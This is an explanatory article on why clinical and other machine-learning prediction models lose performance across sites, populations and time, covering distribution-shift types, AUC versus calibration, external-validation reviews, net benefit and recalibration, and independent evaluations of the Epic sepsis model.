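# Performance loss of deployed machine-learning models across sites, populations and time

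## What counts as a loss of performance?

A predictive machine-learning model is a rule that a computer derives from past cases with known outcomes and then applies to new cases. Hospitals use such models to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, read X-rays and estimate the risk of a heart attack. Lenders and conservationists also use them. Many of these models predict well on data from the source their developers used but less well at another hospital, on other people or in a later year. The cause is generally called distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Distribution shift is unintended, unlike an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change someone makes to an input to cause the model to err.

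Medicine has the best records of the problem. Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, found 2,030 published tests of cardiovascular models on patients from outside the original data. No single number captures the size of the loss, because it depends on the performance measure and the baseline used for comparison. The same model at the same site can show a slight gain under one choice of measure and baseline and a serious loss under another.

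### How the data can differ

Write x for what the model receives about a patient (age, blood results, the pixels of a scan) and y for the outcome it has to predict. The patients of a hospital then follow a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of inputs and outcome. It splits into factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) classifies the usual types of data shift by which factor changes.

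- **Covariate shift:** the inputs P(x) change while P(y | x) stays the same. A model trained on younger patients meets an older population, but a 70-year-old with a particular set of blood results runs the same risk in both places.
- **Label shift:** the frequency of the outcome P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. A disease is commoner at one hospital than at another and produces identical symptoms at both.
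- **Concept shift:** the relation P(y | x) changes while the inputs stay as they were. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of hazy patches on a chest X-ray which, before 2020, a radiologist would have labelled bacterial pneumonia and which might now count as COVID-19 pneumonia. The image is the same and the right answer is different.

These pure types are simplifications, and Butler and colleagues consider mixtures of them more common than not in healthcare. Researchers also disagree on how to classify some ordinary cases, such as a change of scanner. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists a scanner change under covariate shift. Butler and colleagues put it under a fourth type, in which P(x | y) changes and P(y) does not, and *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) has a separate name for shifts of this kind,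 "acquisition shift".

How a loss is classified matters because the remedy depends on it. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the inputs look different. The engineers try the standard correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, but it hardly helps. The second hospital uses different monitors, so the same patient would produce different readings at the two hospitals, and the engineers needed to correct the measurements instead.

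### Where the test data come from

Developers normally hold out part of their data and test the finished model on it. In this internal test, the held-out and training cases come from the same source and so have the same distribution P(x, y). The result shows only whether the model works on other patients from that source. External validation tests the model on data from another site, population or period.

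External validation covers a wide range of tests. Wessler and colleagues accepted any report that claimed to test a model for its original outcome in a population that did not overlap with the original one. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, distinguish tests of reproducibility, on patients very similar to the original ones, from tests of transportability, on patients who are related but different. Results from the two are easy to confuse. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* found only two reports that included an external validation. One tested later patients at a single institution and reported a score of 0.970, where 1 is perfect, and the other tested patients at an independent hospital and reported 0.758. The reviewers warn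 against comparing the scores directly, because they come from different models and different types of external validation.

### What the measures measure

Most medical models predict a risk between 0 and 1, and the hospital picks a threshold above which the model raises an alarm. Accuracy is the share of all patients the model classifies correctly. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease for whom it raises an alarm, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease for whom it does not. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity but reduces specificity.

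The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC or c-statistic) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. *Predicting short- to medium-term care home admission risk in older adults* uses common bands in which a value below 0.70 is poor, 0.70 to 0.79 is acceptable, 0.80 to 0.89 is excellent, and 0.90 or more is outstanding. These bands are a convention and do not measure whether a model improves decisions.

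AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk would not change it. AUC therefore does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% should turn out to have the disease. When calibration is poor, a hospital can often recalibrate the model by adjusting the predicted risks to local frequencies, without retraining it. A uniform adjustment does not change the ranking, so the AUC stays the same.

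An example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.88, and two hospitals use it with the same threshold. The disease is present in 7% of patients at hospital A and 2% at hospital B.

| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 70 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (60% of these) | 42 | 12 |
| False alarms (12% of the others) | 112 | 118 |
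| Positive predictive value | 27% | 9% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 87% |

Staff at A examine between three and four flagged patients for each one who is ill, and staff at B examine nearly eleven. Accuracy is slightly higher at B because the model classifies healthy patients correctly more often than ill ones, and B has a larger share of healthy patients. (A model that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate at B.) The AUC is the same at both hospitals. Van Amsterdam (2024) proves this for any pure label shift in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. Sensitivity depends only on patients who have the disease and specificity only on those who do not, so changing the proportion of the two groups alters neither measure at any threshold. The AUC is determined by these two measures across all thresholds, so it does not change either.

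Calibration does get worse. Suppose the model correctly predicts a 30% risk for a patient at A. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease for a given set of findings fall in proportion to the odds in the population, so a patient at B with the same findings has a risk of about 10%, but the model still predicts 30%.

The pattern reverses under covariate shift, where only P(x) changes. Van Amsterdam shows that a perfectly calibrated model then stays perfectly calibrated, provided the new site has no kinds of patient that were absent from the training data, but its AUC can rise or fall. He expects stable AUC and unstable calibration in diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms, because moving to another clinic mostly changes how common the disease is. He expects the reverse in prognosis, where the patient's present characteristics cause the later outcome. Steady AUC and calibration together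 are therefore weak evidence that a model is robust, since the most likely explanation is that the two sites hardly differed.

The evidence for this scheme is thin so far. Van Amsterdam used Wessler and colleagues' data to compare AUCs at development and at external validation in 1,170 validations, and found that the variance of the relative change was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, and the data did not allow a test of calibration. In systematic reviews of diagnostic models, sensitivity and specificity also vary with how common the disease is, which the pure case rules out. The AUC is constant in the two-hospital example because sick patients are assumed to look the same at both hospitals, which may not be true of real patients.

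### Putting a number on the fall

Percentages of the raw AUC understate a loss, because the useful part of the scale begins at 0.5. Wessler and colleagues therefore count only the part above guessing:

relative change = [(AUC at validation − 0.5) − (AUC at development − 0.5)] ÷ (AUC at development − 0.5)

A value of 0% means no change, and −100% means a complete loss of the ability to tell patients apart. A model that falls from 0.80 to 0.70 has a change of −0.10 ÷ 0.30, a loss of one third, whereas dividing by 0.80 would give a loss of one eighth. With the same fall of 0.10, a model that started at 0.95 loses less than a quarter of its discrimination, and one that started at 0.65 loses two thirds.

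The measure has weaknesses that matter when interpreting averages. It is unstable for weak models, where a drop from 0.55 to 0.50 counts as total loss even though there was little to lose. It also does not reflect calibration or false alarms, so in the example above it would be zero even though the share of alarms that were false rose from 73% to 91%. According to slides on the cardiovascular review from OHDSI (2021), a research network for health data, the clinical significance of a change in discrimination is unclear.

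### Compared with what?

Statements that a model "lost" performance rest on one of three comparisons, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Buyers tend to compare the result with the developer's claim. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) opens with a sepsis model from the American software company Epic that did substantially worse in hospitals than the vendor's figures. Distribution shift may not be the only cause of such a gap. The developer may have defined the outcome differently, counted predictions over another time window or picked favourable patients. The result also seems to depend on who does the testing. Wessler and colleagues found that external validations published in the same article as the model came out 9.8 percentage points better, on the relative scale, than those by unconnected authors. Developers may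 also have chosen patients more similar to those the model was built on, so the difference doesn't prove bias.

Comparing the result with the model's own internal test removes these discrepancies, as long as the outcome and the scoring method stay the same. Most validation studies report this comparison. It cannot show whether a lower result means that the model has gone wrong or that the patients are harder to tell apart.

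Another way to measure performance loss is to compare the deployed model with the best model that could be trained on the new site's own data. Both models are tested on the same patients, so the difference between them is how much retraining could improve performance, which a hospital would want to know before paying for it. This is the rarest of the three comparisons because it requires enough local cases with known outcomes to train a model.

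Much of the difficulty in defining a loss of performance comes from case mix, the make-up of the group on which the model is tested. Any mortality model can easily rank a healthy 30-year-old as lower risk than a frail 85-year-old, but will have difficulty ranking the patients on a ward full of 85-year-olds. If every patient had identical inputs, even a flawless model would have an AUC of 0.5.

Nieboer and colleagues simulated a model with a single predictor, whose standard deviation was 1 in the development population and 0.75 in the validation population. The predictor's true effect on the outcome was the same in both. The median AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.88, which is a loss of nearly a tenth of the model's discrimination above chance (an AUC of 0.5). Refitting the model on the validation population left the AUC at 0.88, because the drop came from the predictor's narrower spread and not from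 an error in the model.

They also ran a version in which the new population was more varied and the predictor's effect weaker. AUC stayed at 0.92, but it would have reached 0.96 if the model's original coefficients had still been correct for the new patients. A more varied case mix can therefore keep AUC high enough to hide incorrect coefficients, just as a narrow case mix can lower AUC when the coefficients are still correct.

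The figure of 0.96 comes from a benchmark called the model-based c-statistic. To calculate it, one draws an artificial outcome at random for each new patient, using the model's predicted risk as the probability, then computes the AUC on these outcomes and averages it over a hundred or more repetitions. The result is the AUC that the model would reach at the new site if all its predicted risks were right. Any difference from the development AUC reflects case mix, and any difference from the AUC observed at the new site reflects faults in the model.

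Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, applied the benchmark to real patients from clinical trials. Their models for acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies) had a median AUC of 0.76 at development and 0.70 in the trials, and the benchmark was 0.71. Case mix therefore explained nearly all of the fall, as one might expect from trials, which admit patients by narrow criteria. For their heart failure and general-population models, it explained closer to half of the fall. A model is still less useful to a doctor whose patients are similar to one another, but when case mix explains the fall, a new model with the same inputs would be unlikely to do better.

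A case study by Nieboer and colleagues includes all the comparisons. They built a model to predict death within six months of a traumatic brain injury from age, a movement score and pupil reaction, and tested it in 14 other studies. Four of those studies are enough to show the range of results.

| Study | AUC at development | AUC observed in the study | Expected if the model were valid | After refitting on the study's own patients |
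|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT I | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| HIT II | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

In SLIN, the model seems to have deteriorated, but refitting it does not improve performance. In HIT I, it seems to have improved slightly, but refitting raises the AUC by 0.07, so the imported model loses about a quarter of the discrimination available from the same three predictors. In HIT II, the AUC is slightly below the development figure, and the shortfall against the refitted model is twice as large. Even the refitted model stays below the expected 0.77 there, which suggests that the predictors were less informative about those patients than the original coefficients implied. In APOE, the AUC rose to 0.85, and refitting added nothing.

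The small differences warrant caution. The confidence interval for the development AUC, 0.67 to 0.74, includes the SLIN result. The refitted models were scored on the same patients used to estimate their coefficients, which slightly inflates their measured performance. A local model with more predictors might have outperformed them.

Cai and colleagues go a step further and divide a fall in performance by cause. Let P be the old population and Q the new one, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average error in each for cases with inputs x. The method constructs a shared population S of cases that are common in both. To find it, the researchers train a second model to guess which population a case comes from and give most weight to the cases it cannot place. The rise in error from P to Q is then the sum of three parts:

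- **Harder cases,** E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]: the new population has more of the cases that the model already found difficult in the old one.
- **A changed relation,** E_S[R_Q − R_P]: cases with the same inputs now have different outcomes.
- **Unfamiliar cases,** E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]: the new population has cases that were rare or absent in training, and the model does badly on them.

Cai and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. Trained in West Virginia, it was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. If the gap arises because Maryland has more cases that are hard to predict, reweighting the West Virginian data may help. If the relation between the inputs and employment differs, the model needs new data from Maryland or additional inputs. If Maryland has unfamiliar cases, the remedy is to survey the groups missing from West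 Virginia. Cai and colleagues admit that the line between harder and unfamiliar cases is somewhat arbitrary. Their method also needs known outcomes from the new population, though far fewer than training a new model there would require.

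## How much do medical models lose when tested elsewhere?

Most medical models do worse on outside data than on their developers' data, though the typical loss is moderate. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected 86 deep-learning algorithms for diagnosis from medical images, all with external validations published between January 2015 and April 2021. On outside data, 70 of the 86 (81%) did worse. On a performance scale from 0 to 1, 42 (49%) lost 0.05 or more and 21 (24%) lost 0.10 or more. The reviewers looked for study features associated with larger losses and found none.

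Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, did a broader review of 535 deep-learning studies published from 2015 to 2019. Of these, 77 reported internal and external results that could be compared directly. Performance fell by 6% on average, and individual results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. It fell by more than 10% in 17 of the 77 studies (22%), close to the 24% in Yu and colleagues' review. The average is a rough guide because the models performed different tasks. The most common task was outlining an organ or a tumour, which researchers score by how much the model's outline overlaps a reference outline, while they usually score diagnostic models by AUC.

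*Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work* provides the largest count for cardiovascular models. It is the full report of the project behind Wessler and colleagues' review, from a Tufts team that keeps a registry of 1,382 such models. At external validation, the median AUC was 0.73, and the part of the AUC above 0.5, the level of guessing, fell by a median of 11.1%. Kelly and colleagues' 6% is a share of the whole AUC, but it can be roughly converted. Taking 6% off their median AUC of 0.90 gives 0.85, a loss of about 13% of the part above 0.5. By this rough comparison, the two fields lose about the same.

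### What the averages hide

For the middle half of the cardiovascular results, the change in discrimination ranged from −32.4% to +2.7%. Models lost more than 80% of their discrimination in 35 validations and matched or exceeded their development performance in 352. The Tufts team reports those 352 as 19% of the 1,846 validations it analysed, but AUCs from both development and validation were available for only 1,147, so the share of actual comparisons is closer to 31%.

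Chance accounts for part of the spread. Validations had a median of 861 patients and a median of 68 patients with the outcome. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.73 from a test of that size has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.80. A model with no real loss could therefore appear to have lost a fifth of its discrimination.

When researchers test a model many times, its performance varies more than chance can explain. The Logistic EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death in heart surgery, has 94 published validations, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.90. The ten most-tested models in the registry each have more than 20 validations, and the performance of nearly all ten ranged from almost useless to excellent. Most validated models have only one or two external validations, and the Tufts team concludes that a single one is unlikely to show how a model will perform elsewhere.

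Newer work on systemic lupus erythematosus, an autoimmune disease, also found a small average difference with a wide spread. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 studies. Pooled sensitivity was 0.92 in the 20 studies with only an internal test and 0.90 in the nine with an external validation. The two groups tested different models, so the 0.02 gap doesn't measure how much any one model's sensitivity fell. Wang and colleagues call the difference significant, but the external group's confidence interval, 0.77 to 0.96, easily includes 0.92.

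A hospital would learn more from the 95% prediction interval, which estimates the range where the result of a new, similar study would fall. For sensitivity at external validation, the interval ran from 0.32 to 0.99. At the lower end, a model would miss about two in three patients who have the condition. The interval is wide partly because there were only nine studies, which also differed in task and type of data. Even so, a clinic can take almost no assurance about its own result from the pooled sensitivity of 0.90.

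### Distance from the original patients

Differences between the original and new patients explain some of the spread. The Tufts team asked clinicians to rate how similar the two populations were in 1,702 validations, without showing them the model's AUC at development or how common the outcome was. They called a population "closely related" if it was a later or geographically separate part of the original data, "related" if it came from a different dataset but had no clinically relevant differences, and "distantly related" if the patients, setting or inclusion criteria differed in any relevant way.

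The team then ran its own tests, applying 108 published models (Gulati and colleagues count 104) to patient records from clinical trials, in 158 combinations of model and dataset. For these tests it could also calculate the model-based benchmark described in the previous section. The last column of the table gives the shortfall against that benchmark. This shortfall excludes the effect of case mix.

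| Median relative change in discrimination | Published validations | The team's own tests | Own tests, against the case-mix benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | −3.7% | none available | none available |
| Related | −9.0% | −30% | −11% |
| Distantly related | −17.2% | −55% | −33% |

The losses in the team's own tests are about three times as large as those in the literature. Much of the gap comes from the narrower mix of patients in the trials. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?* (Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in models that predict recovery from traumatic brain injury. Models built on ordinary patient cohorts and tested in trials lost about 18 percentage points more discrimination than models tested in the same kind of study they were built on, while models built on trials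 and tested in cohorts had no extra loss.

Case mix explains only part of the gap, because on distantly related patients the models still fell a third short of the performance their own predictions implied. Published results may look better because researchers publish favourable results more readily, or because patients in the trials the team could obtain happened to differ more from the original patients. The team describes its datasets as a convenience sample, so it cannot separate these explanations.

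Clinical differences that look minor can reduce a model's performance. Many deaths after a heart attack occur in the first 24 to 48 hours, so a model built on emergency patients to predict death within 30 days may fail on patients already admitted to a ward. Many of the deaths it was trained to predict have happened by then. Differences in treatment can matter too. The Tufts team took a model built on a trial in which every heart attack patient received clot-dissolving drugs and tested it on a second trial, in which fewer than half had received them and patients could be enrolled after leaving hospital. The AUC fell by 24%.

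### When using a model is worse than using none

A fall in AUC does not tell a doctor whether to stop using a model. For that, the Tufts team calculated net benefit, which weighs correct alarms against false ones:

net benefit = (correct alarms − w × false alarms) ÷ number of patients, where w = t ÷ (1 − t)

Here t is the risk at which a doctor would start treatment. A doctor who treats at a risk of 5% accepts 19 unnecessary treatments to catch one case, so each false alarm counts 1/19 as much as a correct alarm.

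Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will have a heart attack. Treating everyone gives (100 − 900/19) ÷ 1,000, or 0.053. If a model flags 65 of the 100 and 300 of the other 900, treating only the flagged patients gives (65 − 300/19) ÷ 1,000, or 0.049. The model spares 600 people a needless treatment, but the 35 missed patients outweigh that. The hospital would do better to treat everyone, even though the model ranks patients much better than chance.

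The team made this calculation for 132 of its tests, using three thresholds: the average risk in the dataset, half that risk and twice that risk. It counted a model as harmful if the model's net benefit was lower than that of the better of two simple policies, treating everyone or treating no one.

| Share of tests in which the model was harmful | At half the average risk | At the average risk | At twice the average risk |
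|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome (28 tests) | 32% | 0% | 25% |
| Acute heart failure (14) | 29% | 29% | 57% |
| Chronic heart failure (28) | 64% | 4% | 43% |
| First cardiovascular disease in the general population (62) | 66% | 8% | 50% |

Only 22 of the 132 tests (17%) were free of harm at all three thresholds. This harm is calculated, and no patient received different care because of the tests. The other 83% include any test in which the model did harm at even one threshold, and most cardiovascular models helped at the average risk. When the threshold is close to the average, even a little information can move a patient to the right side of it. To withhold a generally useful treatment from the few patients at very low risk, doctors need accurate predictions at that extreme, which most of the models did not provide.

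Poor calibration was a large part of the problem. The average prediction error was half the average risk, so predictions would be off by about five percentage points in a population where 10% of patients have the outcome. The error was no smaller for related populations than for distant ones. When the error was below 30% of the average risk, 52% of tests were free of harm, compared with 10% of the other tests. Discrimination mattered to a similar degree, with 50% of tests free of harm when the AUC was at least 0.7 and 9% when it was lower.

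The pooled cohort equations, a widely used cardiovascular risk score, show how this can affect patients. Guidelines recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for people whose predicted ten-year risk was 7.5% or more. Researchers then showed that the equations overestimated risk in several populations, so doctors who followed the guidelines could have treated many people whose true risk was below the threshold. Some critics argued for dropping risk scores and returning to the treatment rules used in trials. Readers of published validations can seldom check for such errors in advance, because 86% of the models in the Tufts registry had no published information about their calibration on outside data.

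### What recalibration repairs

Calibration is the easier fault to correct. The Tufts team adjusted the models to each new dataset with a formula that has two numbers to estimate:

log-odds of the new prediction = a + b × log-odds of the old prediction

Changing only the intercept, a, multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, which suits a place where the disease is simply rarer or more common. Changing the slope, b, also spreads the predictions out or pulls them closer together. A slope below 1 pulls them closer together, which helps when the model's high predictions are too high and its low ones too low.

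Without any adjustment, 17% of the tests were free of harm at all three thresholds. Updating the intercept raised the share to 40%, and updating both the intercept and slope raised it to 66%. Re-estimating the effect of every predictor requires more data but brought no further improvement. For the general-population models, updating the intercept reduced calibration error by a median of 57%, and updating both reduced it by 97%.

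These results favour recalibrating an existing model over building another, but a third of the tests still showed harm at one or more thresholds. In the general-population group, more than 20% of the tests remained harmful at the low and high thresholds even after the team had re-estimated all the coefficients, probably because the predictors did not separate those patients well enough to support decisions so far from the average. The team also appears to have tested the adjusted models on the same data it used to adjust them, which makes them look better than they are. A hospital would need its own outcome records to recalibrate a model, and the team acknowledges that many clinics cannot do so.

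### Scores that were too high to begin with

Some of the measured loss is not caused by moving to a new site. An overfitted model has learned accidental patterns in its training patients, so it does worse on new patients even at the same hospital. If a model's development score comes from the patients used to build it, or from a faulty internal test, the score is too high, and comparing it with a score from another site overstates the harm from distribution shift.

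Overfitting is likely when few patients have the outcome and the developers try many predictors. It gets worse when they select predictors by testing each one separately in the data used to fit the model. Developers can estimate how much overfitting inflates the model's measured performance by refitting the model many times on resampled patients, and then subtract that amount. Retel Helmrich and colleagues found that five of the ten studies behind the brain injury models they examined had used no adequate internal validation.

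They also rated each study with PROBAST, a checklist of flaws in the data and analysis that could bias a model's reported performance, and compared the ratings with 245 external validations.

| Risk of bias in the original study | Median AUC at development | Median AUC at external validation | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.78 | 0.80 | +0.02 |
| Unclear | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| High | 0.86 | 0.79 | −0.06 |

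Models at high and low risk of bias had almost the same median score on outside patients. At development, the median was 0.08 higher for the models at high risk of bias. These medians suggest that those models lost more when tested elsewhere because their developers had overstated their performance, not because they did worse than the others on new patients.

Case mix may also partly explain the high-risk models' high scores at development. Several of these models, including the widely used APACHE II, were developed on intensive-care patients with all kinds of illness, who are easier to rank than patients who all have a serious head injury. The low-risk group is also small, with four models from two studies, and one family of models, IMPACT, supplied 127 of the 245 validations.

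A larger set of cardiovascular data shows the same pattern. Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, used a shortened checklist and found that models at high risk of bias discriminated less well on outside data. According to the Tufts report, the median change in discrimination was −0.9% for models at low risk of bias and −12% for those at high risk. After adjustment for other differences between the studies, the gap was 17 percentage points (confidence interval 7 to 28).

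Taken at face value, this would mean that a carefully built cardiovascular model typically loses almost nothing, and that most of the 11% median loss comes from overly optimistic results at development. However, the estimate rests on only the 20 of 556 models that were at low risk. The team's own tests do show signs of overfitting. For chronic heart failure, the median calibration slope was 0.46, where 1 is ideal, so the predictions were spread about twice as widely as they should have been on the log-odds scale. Among heart failure models overall, those built on small groups of patients tended to lose the most, and case mix did not explain their loss.

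Data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during training, also inflates scores. For example, developers may use data from all their patients to choose the most predictive features and only then set some patients aside for the test. Or one person's voice recordings may be split between the training and test data, so that a model can score well by recognising the speaker. An internal test with leakage may look sound but give a score that the model won't reach on new patients.

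Research on diagnosing Parkinson's disease from voices, movement and brain scans has many of the conditions for such inflation. Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026), in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, reviewed 264 studies, and the median accuracy of the best model in each was 95.3%. This is not directly comparable to the roughly 80% to 84% of cases that specialists diagnose correctly, because the models mostly had to reproduce a diagnosis that a clinician had already made. The median study had 105 participants, and 46 studies reported how many recordings or images they used but gave no usable count of people. Picking the best of several models adds a further upward bias, because the highest score on a small test set is partly due to luck.

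Only 20 of the 264 studies (7.6%) tested a model on an independent dataset. Ten of these allowed a direct comparison, and performance fell in eight of the ten. Pinto Neto and Pinho warn against treating this as an estimate of the usual loss, because the studies are few and varied. They also read only a sample of the eligible literature and favoured frequently cited papers. When they checked the abstracts they had left out, they found similar accuracies, with a median of 95.8% against 96.7% in the abstracts they selected.

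Selective publication can make the average loss look too large or too small. If researchers publish a model because its internal score came out unusually high, its next score will tend to be lower even if nothing has changed, which exaggerates the loss. Published losses will be too small if researchers hold back disappointing external results. Kelly and colleagues suspect selective publication in radiology because so many models scored highly on both internal and external tests. The evidence that developers flatter their own models is weaker than it first appears, because the advantage of 9.8 percentage points for validations published together with the model was no longer statistically significant once the Tufts team allowed for other differences between the studies.

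External validation was missing for 58% of the models in the cardiovascular registry and 69% of the studies in Kelly and colleagues' radiology review. Nobody knows whether these models would lose more or less performance than the ones researchers chose to test. Nearly all the radiology evidence also comes from stored records. Of the 535 studies in that review, 13 followed patients forward in time, and one of those evaluated a model under real working conditions.

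## What did hospitals find when they checked the Epic sepsis model?

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the Epic sepsis model when independent researchers first tested it, so most of the evidence about it comes from ordinary care. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors miss many cases. Epic Systems sells the medical records software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the model, which scores each patient from 0 to 100 for sepsis and updates the score about every 15 minutes. This first version was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts from the patient's record. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built it on data from 405,000 hospital visits or stays.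 Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's academic health system between December 2018 and October 2019. They found an AUC of 0.63. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the model's margin above that was between half and three fifths smaller than Epic had reported.

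Michigan set the alarm at a score of 6, within the range Epic suggested. The model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Patients developed sepsis in 843 of those stays (12%), so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients for each one with sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). In most of the 843 it caught, doctors had given antibiotics in time anyway, which leaves 183 stays, 7% of all those with sepsis, in which an alarm might have helped.

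The workload is much larger if staff respond to every alarm. The researchers estimated that clinicians who reassessed a patient each time the score passed 6 would need to evaluate 109 patients to find one with sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

### What counts as sepsis, and from when

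Epic and the Michigan team measured different things, so the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures does not by itself show that the model worked less well in Michigan. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. It also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that federal agencies use and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about the definition and timing of sepsis.

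In 2024 another Michigan team, Kamran and colleagues, measured how much the timing matters. Their analysis covered about 77,000 adult patients, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). They calculated the AUC three times, cutting off the predictions at a different point each time.

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the stay | 0.87 |
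| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The hospital and the model stayed the same throughout, so distribution shift cannot explain the fall. The highest figure is above Epic's range, and the lowest is close to chance. Michigan could have confirmed Epic's claim or found the model nearly useless, depending on which predictions it counted.

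The likely reason is that the score reflects doctors' own suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and antibiotics, those orders enter the record, and the patient's score rises. Version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor. This resembles the data leakage described in the previous section, except that here the information is in the record when the model runs. It arrives too late to help because the doctor already suspects sepsis. Some of the fall may also occur because prediction is harder before a doctor has begun to investigate, when the record holds fewer test results.

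Timing affects the share of correct alarms as well. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in Houston, where version 1 raised 7,183 alarms during 2023. If an alarm counts as correct only when sepsis follows within six hours, 7.6% were correct. If sepsis at any time during the encounter counts, the figure for the same alarms is 31.4%. But half of the alarms for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. (The lower percentage is uncertain, because the paper gives both 550 and 1,126 as the number of alarms in the six hours before sepsis.)

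### Epic's replies

Epic disputed the 2021 results. In a statement in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company said the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. It also called their threshold low. Epic said a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. The company also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see the full formula on their own systems.

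Epic is right that a higher threshold would have reduced the number of false alarms, which exceeded 6,000, but the model would then have missed even more sepsis cases than the 67% it already missed. The AUC would have stayed at 0.63, because changing the threshold doesn't change how the model ranks patients. Tuning could hardly have raised it either, because version 1 had fixed coefficients, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

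Epic also said that its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Deaths matter more than AUC, and even a weak model could help if it makes staff think of sepsis more often. But the association does not show that the model caused the reduction, because a hospital that introduces a sepsis alarm may also be improving its sepsis care in other ways.

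### The same model at nine hospitals

Definitions and timing cannot explain all of the variation, because version 1 also performed very differently across hospitals within a single study. Lyons and colleagues tested it in 2023 at nine hospitals in one network. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained each hospital's results from Lyons and colleagues for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

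| Hospital | Admissions | Share with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |

With so many patients, chance explains almost none of the spread. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The table also shows lower AUCs at hospitals with higher sepsis rates, but hospitals A and B account for most of that pattern. Among the other seven, the sepsis rate is only weakly related to the AUC.

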